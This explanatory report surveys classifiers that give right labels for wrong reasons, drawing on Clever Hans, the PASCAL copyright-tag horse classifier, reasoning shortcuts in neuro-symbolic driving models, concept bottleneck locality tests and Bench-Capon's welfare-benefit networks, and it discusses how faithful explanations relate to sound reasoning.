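# Right and wrong predictions for the wrong reasons: false concepts, false relations and false probabilities in classifiers, and the misleading explanations they produce

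## Right labels, wrong labels and the reasons behind them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "horse" or "car" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers supply many inputs with their correct labels, adjust the program's internal settings until its answers match, and then measure its test accuracy, which is how often it is right on new examples. Test accuracy does not measure how the program arrived at its labels, so a classifier can score well by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the correct label in the data. Researchers call such a classifier right for the wrong reasons. It tends to fail when the cue is absent, and explanations of its answers can mislead readers.

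The difficulty starts with learning by example. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells a story about a father who points out sports cars to his son. The boy says he understands, then calls an old red Volkswagen Beetle a sports car because he thinks all sports cars are red. The father had pointed out the right cars, but they fitted more than one rule, and the boy learned the wrong one.

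### The parts of a classifier

A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, from the brightness of one pixel to the colour of a bird's wing. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "red light" or "handle". A relation is the rule that determines the label from the concepts. Suppose a program in a car must choose between "stop" and "go" from a camera image, and the correct rule is to stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the crossing. "Red light" and "pedestrian" are the concepts, and the "or" that joins them is the relation.

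In symbols, the model takes an input x and computes

x → c = f(x) → y = β(c)

The concept extractor f turns the image into a set of concepts c, and the inference layer β turns those concepts into a label y. This notation comes from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to models that join neural networks to explicit rules. Many classifiers also give a predicted probability p(y|x), a number between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence in label y given input x. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), the ideal model recovers the true concepts and combines them with the true inference layer.

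A model can fall short of that ideal in three places and still give the correct label:

- **At f, a false concept.** The quantity that the designers call "red light" responds to the brake lights of the car in front, which usually come on when the traffic light is red.
- **At β, a false relation.** The model detects lights and pedestrians correctly but has learned to stop for red lights alone. Its labels stay correct as long as pedestrians cross only on red.
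- **At p, a false probability.** The model gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 in situations where stopping is correct only 80% of the time. Calibration is the name for agreement between the two figures.

Training on labels alone does not remove such faults. For instance, a model can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it assigns the wrong meanings to concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes such an assignment as logically indistinguishable from the correct one when the model is trained only on labels.

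### Sound reasons and spurious cues

A model's reasons are sound when its concepts, relations and probabilities match those that make the label correct. This use of "sound" follows *The XAI Paradox* (Steging, Schomaker and Verheij, 2019), which discusses systems that perform well although their internal rationale is unsound. Ross sets a slightly different standard, under which a model is right for the right reasons only if its rules generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. A model may meet the first condition but not the second by finding a real regularity that no expert has noticed. That regularity can still be a sound reason, because expert knowledge is only evidence of soundness, though usually the best available.

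A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the data but does not make the label correct. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the two always occur together in the data. A shortcut exists when a model bases its decision on such a correlation.

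Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to judge by the bird, but if the task is to judge by the habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's shape is spurious. The correlation between water and waterbirds is world-induced, because the two occur together in nature. Other correlations are sampling-induced, meaning they result from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

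Models learn spurious cues even when relevant features are available. Training rewards whatever reduces errors, and the label does not specify how the model should reach it. A model tends to learn the cue if the cue is simpler or less noisy than the relevant features. A very large model may also memorise the few training examples that the cue gets wrong, so it can eliminate those errors without learning anything better.

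### Clever Hans and the copyright tag

The standard example of right answers for wrong reasons is Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher. Hans seemed to add, read and keep track of the calendar, and he gave his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission concluded in 1904 that no trick was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then reported controlled tests in *Clever Hans*, first published in 1907. He had people show the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. In tests with large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

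The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking the question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the number they expected, which stopped it. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

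Machine learning researchers call models that behave this way "Clever Hans" predictors, after the horse. The best-known example comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. The other was a deep neural network already trained on a larger image collection. They performed almost equally well on the "horse" category, where the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45 and the neural network 81.60. Average precision measures, out of 100, how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that do not.

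The researchers then applied an attribution method, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the prediction and displays the scores as a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About 20% of the horse pictures in the benchmark had this kind of tag, and the people who built and used the benchmark had not noticed. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer predicted a horse, while the network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier predicted a horse.

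A tag that appears on one horse picture in five cannot account for the whole score. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding tournaments, and there the classifier relied on hurdles and other surroundings. In some pictures it responded to the horse and rider, so the same model can classify some pictures for sound reasons and others for unsound ones. The classifier also recognised boats by the water beneath them, a world-induced cue, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

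The tag also shows that false concepts and false relations are not always separate faults. One could say that the classifier's internal evidence for "horse" tracks a piece of text, which is a false concept, or equally that the classifier detects the text correctly but ties it to the wrong label, which is a false relation. The Fisher vector classifier contains no named concepts that would show which description is right.

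### The four combinations

A label is right or wrong, and the reasons behind it are sound or unsound, which gives four combinations.

| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | The neural network labels a picture "horse" because of the horse and rider | The Fisher vector classifier labels a picture "horse" because of the copyright tag |
| **Wrong label** | A classifier relies on a man's beard and still labels him a woman | The Fisher vector classifier labels a sports car "horse" because of the copyright tag |

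The beard example comes from Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), who counted the predictions in each cell of a similar grid in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*. They trained a neural network to label the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, and three people judged the heatmaps for 750 test pictures. The judges were to call the network's attention reasonable only if the marked area held enough detail to classify the person and nothing unrelated, such as a bicycle. The network labelled 616 pictures correctly (82%), but its attention was unreasonable in half of these (310) and reasonable in the other 306. Of the 134 pictures it got wrong, its attention was reasonable in 33 and unreasonable in 101.

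Gao and colleagues then retrained the network, using 295 pictures on which a person had marked where the attention should lie. The share of pictures with a right label and reasonable attention rose from 41% to 69%. Accuracy barely moved, from 82% to 83%, and most of the remaining errors now came with reasonable attention (94 of 128). The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so bicycles and other contextual objects presumably still helped predict the labels, and giving them up brought no visible gain in accuracy. The rise to 69% is also weaker evidence of better reasons than it appears, because the retraining adjusted the network to make its heatmaps match people's markings. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the heatmaps rather than in the network's reasons for its labels.

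A wrong label for fully sound reasons is rarer than these counts imply. If the concepts and the relation are correct, and the input contains enough information to determine the label, then the label must be correct too. A wrong label for sound reasons therefore requires an ambiguous input, such as a blurred photograph. A model that gives a label a probability of 0.9, and is right in nine out of ten such cases, will be wrong in the tenth without any fault in its reasons. The beard example does not meet this standard, because a heatmap shows where the evidence was, not how the model used it. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, also found wrong answers with reasonable attention, and in some of these cases the model had missed the regions relevant to the answer.

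### One fault before and after the cue disappears

The classifier uses the same rule when it labels the tagged horse correctly and the tagged car incorrectly. Because the rule relies on the tag, it gives right labels for the wrong reason while tags and horses appear together, and wrong labels once they don't. Ross writes that if conditions change, models that were right for the wrong reasons "will simply be wrong". Not every error arises this way, since a model may never have learned anything useful about some inputs. The fault may also go unnoticed if the cue keeps appearing with the class it predicts.

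Suppose a test set has 100 images, 50 from each of two classes, and a cue points to the correct class in 95 of them. A model that uses only the cue is right exactly when the cue agrees with the label, so its accuracy is 95%. Another model uses a valid feature and also has 95% accuracy, but its 5 errors are unrelated to the cue.

| How the cue relates to the label | Images in which they agree | Accuracy of the cue-only model | Accuracy of the model with the sound feature |
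|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original data | 95 of 100 | 95% | 95% |
| Unlinked | about 50 of 100 | about 50% | 95% |
| Reversed | 5 of 100 | 5% | 95% |

When cue and label are unlinked, the cue points to one class or the other regardless of the truth. Each class makes up half of the images, so the cue is right about half the time by chance. Pfungst created the unlinked condition when he kept the number from the questioner, and he set the cue against the correct answer when he held still until the fourteenth tap. (Hans fell to 8% and not to 50% because he had many numbers to choose from.)

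Ordinary test accuracy measures performance only under the original condition. Developers commonly split one collection at random into training and test sets, so the cue agrees with the label about equally often in both. Both models score 95%, and more test images from the same source would make that figure more precise without distinguishing the models. The cue-only model misclassifies all 5 images where the cue disagrees with the label, while the other model should get nearly all of them right. But an investigator must already suspect the cue to pick out those images, and nobody suspected the copyright tag. Many classifiers combine a cue with relevant features. Their accuracy would fall less than the cue-only model's when the cue stops matching the label, so their reliance on it would be harder to detect.

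### Faithful explanations of unsound reasons

People cannot distinguish the two models by accuracy, so they turn to explanations. Ross defines an explanation as something that gives reliable information about the rules behind a prediction. That definition excludes unreliable explanations, but people receive those too and act on them, so a wider definition is more useful here. In this report, an explanation is any account that someone offers of why a model gave a prediction, whether a heatmap, a list of features, a rule or a sentence.

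An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that measures of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor should they rely on correct labels, because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will depart from the model on some inputs. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a true argument for the answer.

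There is good evidence that the heatmap marking the copyright tag is faithful. When the researchers removed the marked area, a test Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure, the prediction changed. When they put the tag on a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The reason the heatmap reveals is still unsound, because a copyright tag does not make an animal a horse. A heatmap of the same prediction that marked the horse's head would look far more convincing but would be unfaithful.

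Steging and colleagues hold that when a system's reasoning is unsound, its explanation is unsound as well. This is true of the heatmap as a guide to recognising horses, since it would teach a reader something false. But the heatmap describes the classifier correctly, and it led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the fault.

The copyright tag was easy to check because an editor can cut such a small object out of a picture. More often, researchers cannot observe what a model used and must rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. The strength of a claim that an explanation is faithful therefore depends on the test used to support it.

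## False concepts: features that do not mean what they are taken to mean

People can mistake a feature's meaning in two ways. A stand-in is a spurious cue that a model uses in place of the property that makes the label correct, such as the water behind a bird instead of the bird, or the copyright tag in the horse pictures. A misnamed concept is an internal quantity that has a name, such as "red light", but responds to something else.

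Testing on sufficiently varied pictures exposes a stand-in, but a misnamed concept can yield the right label for every input the task allows. It may cause errors only when someone changes the rule or uses the concept for another purpose.

### Water and hospital markers

A classifier that sorts birds by their background will label a duck on a lawn a landbird. Similarly, a model trained on medical scans can rely on text in the image, such as a marker that identifies the hospital. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) lists textual metadata in X-ray scans among the well-known shortcuts, alongside watermarks and background pixels.

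Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of chest X-rays, and each prints its own marker in the corner. At the first hospital 80% of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second 20% do. A model that uses only the marker can label 80% of all the scans correctly. It labels every patient at the first hospital ill, including the healthy fifth, and misses every case at the second, so it cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones at either hospital. Adding scans on which the marker does not predict pneumonia would make the marker useless as a cue, but more data may not help with misnamed concepts.

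### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

Marconato and colleagues study neuro-symbolic models, in which the concept extractor is a neural network and the inference layer is a fixed, correct rule. Developers usually train such models on labels alone, because having people mark every concept in every image is expensive.

Their main example is the car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. These two yes-or-no concepts give four possible situations.

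| What is in front of the car | Correct action | Reports from the concept extractor that lead to the correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |

The extractor has one acceptable report for the clear road and three for each of the other three situations. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from true situations to reported ones. All 27 fit every label, but only one is the intended map. The calculation assumes that the network can learn any map and that all four situations occur in the training data.

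In one of the other 26 maps, the network outputs "red light" for a red light, a pedestrian or both, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should, and nobody could distinguish it from a car that uses the correct map by watching it drive.

The number of maps grows quickly, because each of the M situations that share a label can be mapped to any of those M, which gives M^M maps. Suppose there is a third concept, "green light", and the car may go only if the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. One of the eight combinations then means "go" and seven mean "stop", so 7^7 = 823,543 maps fit every label.

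To state the condition in general, let c now be the true state of the concepts and α(c) the state that the extractor reports, with β as the rule. The labels are all correct if

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every true state c in the training data. In these terms, a reasoning shortcut is a map α that meets the condition but changes at least one state. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such maps to symmetries in the rule. The driving rule has one: "pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian", so the two concepts can trade places without affecting any label.

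Marconato and colleagues then use the trained extractor in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Suppose the extractor uses the map described above, and during an emergency a person steps onto the road where there is no red light. The extractor reports a red light and no pedestrian, the rule permits driving on, and the ambulance drives at the person. Both rules and every label in the first task are correct. The error occurs only because the extractor reports a pedestrian as a red light.

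Other shortcuts do less harm. Of the 27 maps, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another 8 would only make it wait needlessly at a red light with nobody on the road. The remaining 4 give the correct decision in both tasks. One is the intended map, and the other three get the light wrong only when a pedestrian is present, in which case the light doesn't affect the decision.

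### Rule, data, network and loss

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that decide whether shortcuts exist: the rule, the coverage of the training data, the maps the network can learn, and the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Each factor changes the count in the driving example. The counts below include the intended map and follow from the condition above.

| Change to the driving example | Factor | Maps that fit |
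|---|---|---|
| None | | 27 |
| The model trains on the ordinary task and the emergency task together | Rule | 4 |
| No training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together | Coverage | 36 |
| The network determines each concept from the matching object alone | Learnable maps | 1 |
| Training also penalises the model if the original situation cannot be reconstructed from the reported concepts | Loss | 6 |

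A rule allows no shortcuts if every concept state has its own label. Adding a second task helps because it separates states that the first task treats alike. Marconato and colleagues tested this on three pairs of handwritten digits, training models to predict the sum, the product or both. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 100. They used three neuro-symbolic designs. DeepProbLog applies the rule through probabilistic logic, Logic Tensor Networks use a logic with degrees of truth, and the Semantic Loss penalises outputs that break the rule.

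Models trained only on sums had an F1 score of about 0 for the digits themselves, although one design scored 99.5 on the sums. Models trained only on products scored between 38 and 78 on the digits. When trained on both tasks, all three designs scored above 98 on the digits.

**Coverage.** If a state never occurs in training, the network can give it any label, which is why the count rises from 27 to 36. Marconato and colleagues created this problem by training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. The models could then read even digits as odd ones and odd digits as even ones and still get the sums right (4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12, for example). Their F1 scores were between 85 and 99 for the sums and below 1 for the digits.

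Models can learn a shortcut even when the training data include every combination. In another test, the label was the parity of three bits, that is, whether the number of ones was odd. Each label fits four of the eight possible combinations. The network received the true bits as input, so it had no difficult images to interpret, and the training data included all eight combinations. All 30 nearly optimal models of each design learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, again with every combination present, between 83% and 100% of the models did.

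A network that processes both digits at once can report any pair of digits with the right sum. Disentanglement limits the mappings the network can learn by making each reported concept depend only on its own true concept, for example by passing each digit through the network separately. It reduced the share of models with shortcuts to zero in both tests with complete data.

Disentanglement does not always prevent false concepts, however. The models that confused even and odd digits were already disentangled. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an even simpler example, in which a network computing the parity of two bits reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 but still gets every label right. Disentanglement also requires developers to isolate the part of the input that shows each object, which is easy for two separate digits but much harder for a street scene.

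Training can penalise a model if the input cannot be reconstructed from the model's concepts. This penalty prevents the model from giving two situations the same report, but the model can still swap their reports. In the driving example, the three stopping situations must receive three different reports, which can be assigned in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

Developers can also use concept annotations in the loss, by penalising every concept that the model gets wrong. Annotating every concept in every possible combination would remove all shortcuts, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept. On the even and odd digits, Marconato and colleagues found no single remedy that worked in all three designs. When they combined partial annotations with a reconstruction penalty and a penalty for using only a few concept values, the F1 score for the digits reached 96.2 and 98.5 in two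 designs, but only 47.2 in the third.

### Evidence from real driving scenes

Digits are a convenient test because researchers know every true concept. Marconato and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes annotated with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. They trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone, with a rule that encoded safety constraints. Its F1 score was 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. For some actions, the model predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

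The concepts are hard to recognise in these images, and even an extractor trained directly on the concept annotations scored only 60.3. We can therefore attribute about 21 of the 61 points between 39.4 and a perfect score to training on labels alone. Adding concept annotations to DeepProbLog's training raised its concept score to 60.5 but lowered its action score to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two versions by action accuracy would pick the one with the worse concepts.

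### What the theory proves and assumes

The central theorem of Marconato and colleagues gives the exact number of maps that fit the labels and turn each true state into one definite reported state. If there is more than one such map, more data of the same kind cannot identify the intended one. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* restates a later result, that any model that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the true concepts if two conditions hold. The intended map must be the only such map, and the model must be unable to fit the labels equally well by dividing its confidence between concept states that lead to different labels.

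The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The rule is correct, and the true concepts contain everything needed to determine the label.
- The input shows the true concepts unambiguously.
- Each combination of concepts has exactly one label.
- Training reaches the best possible fit.

The second assumption fails in ordinary traffic, for example when a parked van hides a pedestrian. The fourth rarely holds exactly, so Marconato and colleagues selected nearly optimal models for their tests with complete data. Software can estimate the number of available shortcuts before training, but this count does not predict how often training will end in one. The experiments are better evidence of that. If the model must learn the rule as well as the concepts, more shortcuts are possible. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* calls these joint reasoning shortcuts.

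*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* also describes a theorem by Wang and colleagues that does not require a perfect fit. It applies when one network reads each of k inputs separately and, in cases where all k inputs have the same value, the rule gives a different label for each value. This covers addition, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but not the parity of two bits, since 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1. The concept error is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error as the label error approaches zero. This guarantee is loose, since with two digits, reducing the label error from 4% to 1% only halves the bound on the concept error.

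### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

Concept bottleneck models also predict labels through named concepts, but standard ones learn those concepts from human annotations. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models read each concept from the part of the image that shows it, a property they call locality.

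One experiment used photographs of birds annotated with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. It blacked out the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured how far the model's prediction for that concept moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, then repeated the test with a part that belongs to a different concept. If a model reads wing colour from the wing, its prediction should move a lot when the wing is blacked out and hardly at all when another part is. The average shifts were 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for the other. On a collection of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the shifts were 0.144 and 0.095, so the relevant region mattered somewhat more there.

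In one picture, the researchers covered the bird's tail and the prediction for "tail colour" did not change. They conclude that the models infer the tail's colour from the body or head, which stand in for the tail. The prediction is usually right, because the colours of a bird's parts tend to go together, but it would probably be wrong for a bird with an unusual tail. However, a model might use both the tail and the body, and rely on the body when it cannot see the tail. The small difference between the two averages therefore shows that the models do not need the relevant part, but it does not show that they ignore it when it is visible.

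Correlations between concepts can explain much of this. Raman and colleagues give the example of a collection in which every fruit is a cherry. "Red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together, so a model cannot learn to tell them apart. Annotations do not help, since both concepts receive the same annotation in every image.

The researchers also built images that rule out this explanation. Each image contained triangles and squares in fixed positions, and the shape in one position gave no information about the shape in another. All the models identified the shapes perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes elsewhere in the image that most altered a concept prediction. These changes shifted predictions by at least 0.4 on average in every model, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models, which had seven layers. Depth mattered even when the researchers held the number of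 adjustable settings constant. Because such a search can produce images unlike anything a camera would record, it shows that irrelevant regions can influence a concept prediction, but not that they do so in ordinary use.

Raman and colleagues tested three newer designs on the bird photographs, and none solved the problem. In each, the shifts from relevant and irrelevant masks differed by no more than 0.001. Training on more combinations of concepts did help, making predictions for a concept steadier when its true value stayed the same and the rest of the image changed.

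### Whether names matter while the labels are right

An engineer might object that if a car always stops when it should, it doesn't matter whether the internal unit that stopped it is called "red light" or "unit 7". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* largely supports this objection when the only goal is accurate labels that comply with the rule. It describes a game in which a program must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. A program that swaps the two names plays just as well.

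If two concepts have only had their names swapped, developers can also repair the error easily by comparing the reported concepts with a few annotated examples and swapping the names back. Renaming fails when the network has merged two concepts, as in the car whose "red light" unit also covers pedestrians, because no new name for that unit can show whether a person was on the road.

The objection is weakest when developers reuse the concepts, which is one of the main reasons for building models with named concepts. The ambulance is one example. In another, developers train the car further to recognise stop signs, and the network may learn to treat a stop sign as a red light, since both mean "stop". Both examples are constructed, not recorded accidents, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* acknowledges that it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications. But the digit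 experiments do show that a model can predict labels well even when its concepts are almost entirely wrong, and such concepts would be useless in a task that required identifying the digits.

False concepts can also undermine formal verification, in which engineers write down a property that a system must have, such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road", and a program tries to prove it mathematically. The proof needs a definition of "pedestrian", which neuro-symbolic verification takes from a trained concept extractor. If engineers verify the ambulance with the extractor that never reports a pedestrian, the proof succeeds because the property never requires the ambulance to stop. The proof is valid, but it covers only what the extractor reports, so the ambulance can still drive at a person.

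## False relations: correct features combined by the wrong rule

A classifier has a false relation when it detects every concept correctly but combines them by the wrong rule. The previous section covered the opposite fault, false concepts combined by the correct rule.

A rule can lack a condition, as when a car stops for red lights but not for pedestrians. It can treat one condition as sufficient when the true rule requires more, as when a filter for abusive messages flags every message that mentions a minority group. It can contain a wrong exception, such as one that lets an ambulance ignore pedestrians as well as red lights in an emergency. It can also ignore how the parts are arranged. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a rule that checks only which words occur gives the same result for both.

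To demonstrate a false relation, researchers must know the true rule and be sure that the model received the right concepts. They can rarely do either with photographs, but they can do both with invented legal cases, because they write the rule and feed the facts of each case directly into the model.

### Six conditions for a welfare benefit

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet all six of its conditions:

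1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a certain distance if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

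Twelve facts determine whether an applicant is eligible, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. The 1,200 ineligible cases came in six groups of 200, one for each eligibility condition. Every case in a group failed that group's condition, and the program filled in the other facts at random.

He trained three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of units between input and output). On 2,000 new cases they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

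Bench-Capon then generated applicants who met every condition except possibly the first, and varied their age from 0 to 100. The output should have been 0 below pensionable age and 1 above it. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have granted a pensioner's benefit to a small child. The three-layer network responded to age, but it accepted people far too young and set the thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of 5. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied the distance to the hospital in the same way, all three networks gave an output close to 1 at every distance.

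The networks could ignore two conditions because most ineligible applicants failed several. If a network misses that someone is too young, it can still reject that person for having too much capital. Bench-Capon estimated the effect by assuming that a random applicant meets any one condition half the time. His arithmetic amounts to a short formula. A network that knows k of the six conditions wrongly accepts

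200 × (6 − k) / 2^k

of the 1,200 ineligible applicants. There are 200 × (6 − k) cases aimed at conditions the network does not know, and each has a 1 in 2^k chance of meeting all the conditions it does know. With one known condition the network makes 500 mistakes, with two 200, with three 75 and with four only 25. Twenty-five mistakes in 2,400 cases is an accuracy of about 99%, very close to what the networks achieved.

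Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% on a further test set in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored 83%, since it would have wrongly accepted a third of the ineligible applicants, who made up half the set. The networks had therefore learned some of those four conditions imperfectly as well.

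Bench-Capon next trained new networks on cases of this harder kind. The three-layer network never got much above 80%, but the other two reached about 98% on single-failure cases and kept their 99% on the original test. The rule they learned was also closer to the true one. Women now qualified at 45 and men at 50. Both ages were 15 years too low, but the five-year gap between the sexes was correct.

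Real applications might resemble the second training set, because people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply for it. Bench-Capon considered this argument plausible but not conclusive, since it requires applicants to understand the conditions. He also pointed out that nobody could construct the second training set without already knowing the conditions. A developer who doesn't know them cannot tell which kind of data they have, and measuring accuracy doesn't help, because each network does well on data like its own training set.

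### More data and better data

The 1993 networks and their training set were small. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, using the original 2,400 cases and a larger set of 50,000. They ran each version 50 times and measured accuracy on the age and distance conditions separately. The table gives their average results for networks with one hidden layer.

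| Training cases | Original kind of test | Single-failure test | Age and sex only | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, often failing several conditions | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, often failing several conditions | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, failing exactly one | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, failing exactly one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

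Half of the cases in the distance test are eligible, so 50.1% is no better than a guess. Twenty times as much data of the original kind raised that figure to 64.4%, while 2,400 cases of the better kind raised it to 85.8%. The improvement from 99.0% to 99.8% on the original test is almost no evidence of whether the network learned the missing conditions. In the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, only about 19% of random applicants have enough contributions and 30% have little enough capital, so a network that ignored age and distance but knew the other four conditions would also score about 99.8%.

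The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the rule's other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, leaving only age and distance, two-layer networks scored 99.9% on the age test and 98.1% on the distance test, even though some ineligible applicants still failed both. This result does not show which removal mattered, but Bench-Capon had found that irrelevant facts made little difference, so the more likely explanation is that the other four conditions had made age and distance almost unnecessary.

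### The duty to repair damage in Dutch law

Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule, from the part of the Dutch civil code that determines when someone must repair damage done to another person. In words, the rule is:

duty to repair = damage AND causation AND imputable AND unlawful AND NOT (statutory breach AND NOT protective purpose)

imputable = fault OR law OR common opinion

unlawful = breach of an unwritten norm OR ((statutory breach OR violation of a right) AND NOT justification)

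An act is imputable if the person was at fault or must answer for the cause by law or common opinion. Under the exception at the end of the first line, breaking a statute creates no duty if the statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. The rule uses ten yes-or-no features, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible cases, and the duty exists in 112 of them.

The researchers trained networks on 5,000 cases, which cover almost every possible case, and on 500 cases, which cover about 35% of them. The duty existed in half of the cases in each set. With 5,000 cases, the networks with one and two hidden layers made no errors on any test, and the network with three made very few. The researchers note that a developer who had every possible case could look up the answer.

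To test imputability by itself, they selected the 128 cases that meet every other requirement. In 112 of these at least one ground for imputability is present and the duty exists. In the remaining 16 there is none, and the output should be 0. (The formulas in Steging, Renooij and colleagues, *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, attach the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability" the wrong way round, but the statute quoted there and the size of the test set both fit the account given here.)

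After training on 500 cases, the three-layer network scored 98.23% on the general test. Its mean output on the non-imputable cases was 0.875. Steging and colleagues take this to mean that the network wrongly predicted a duty in 87.5% of them, and conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability.

The accuracy that they report for the same test set implies a lower figure. The three-layer network scored 91.45% on the 128 cases, which means about 11 errors. If all the errors fell among the 16 non-imputable cases, as the mean output of 1 on the others indicates, the network got about 68% of those 16 wrong. The same calculation gives these results for the three designs:

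| Hidden layers | General test | Imputability test | Implied errors among non-imputable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.45% | 91.22% | 70% |
| Two | 99.03% | 94.38% | 45% |
| Three | 98.23% | 91.45% | 68% |

A mean output can differ from the share of errors, since a network can output 0.6 or 0.9 as well as 0 or 1. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because if 68% of the outputs were above 0.5 and the rest below it, the mean could be at most about 0.84. The figures for unlawfulness disagree too. A mean output of 0.018 on lawful acts implies almost no errors, whereas the reported accuracy implies errors in about a fifth of them. The means and the accuracies may come from different runs or calculations. The accuracies are probably more reliable, because the researchers report them for every design with their variation over 50 runs. The three-layer network got most of the non-imputable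 cases wrong by either figure. The two-layer network got more than half of them right according to the accuracies, so "largely ignored" is too strong for it.

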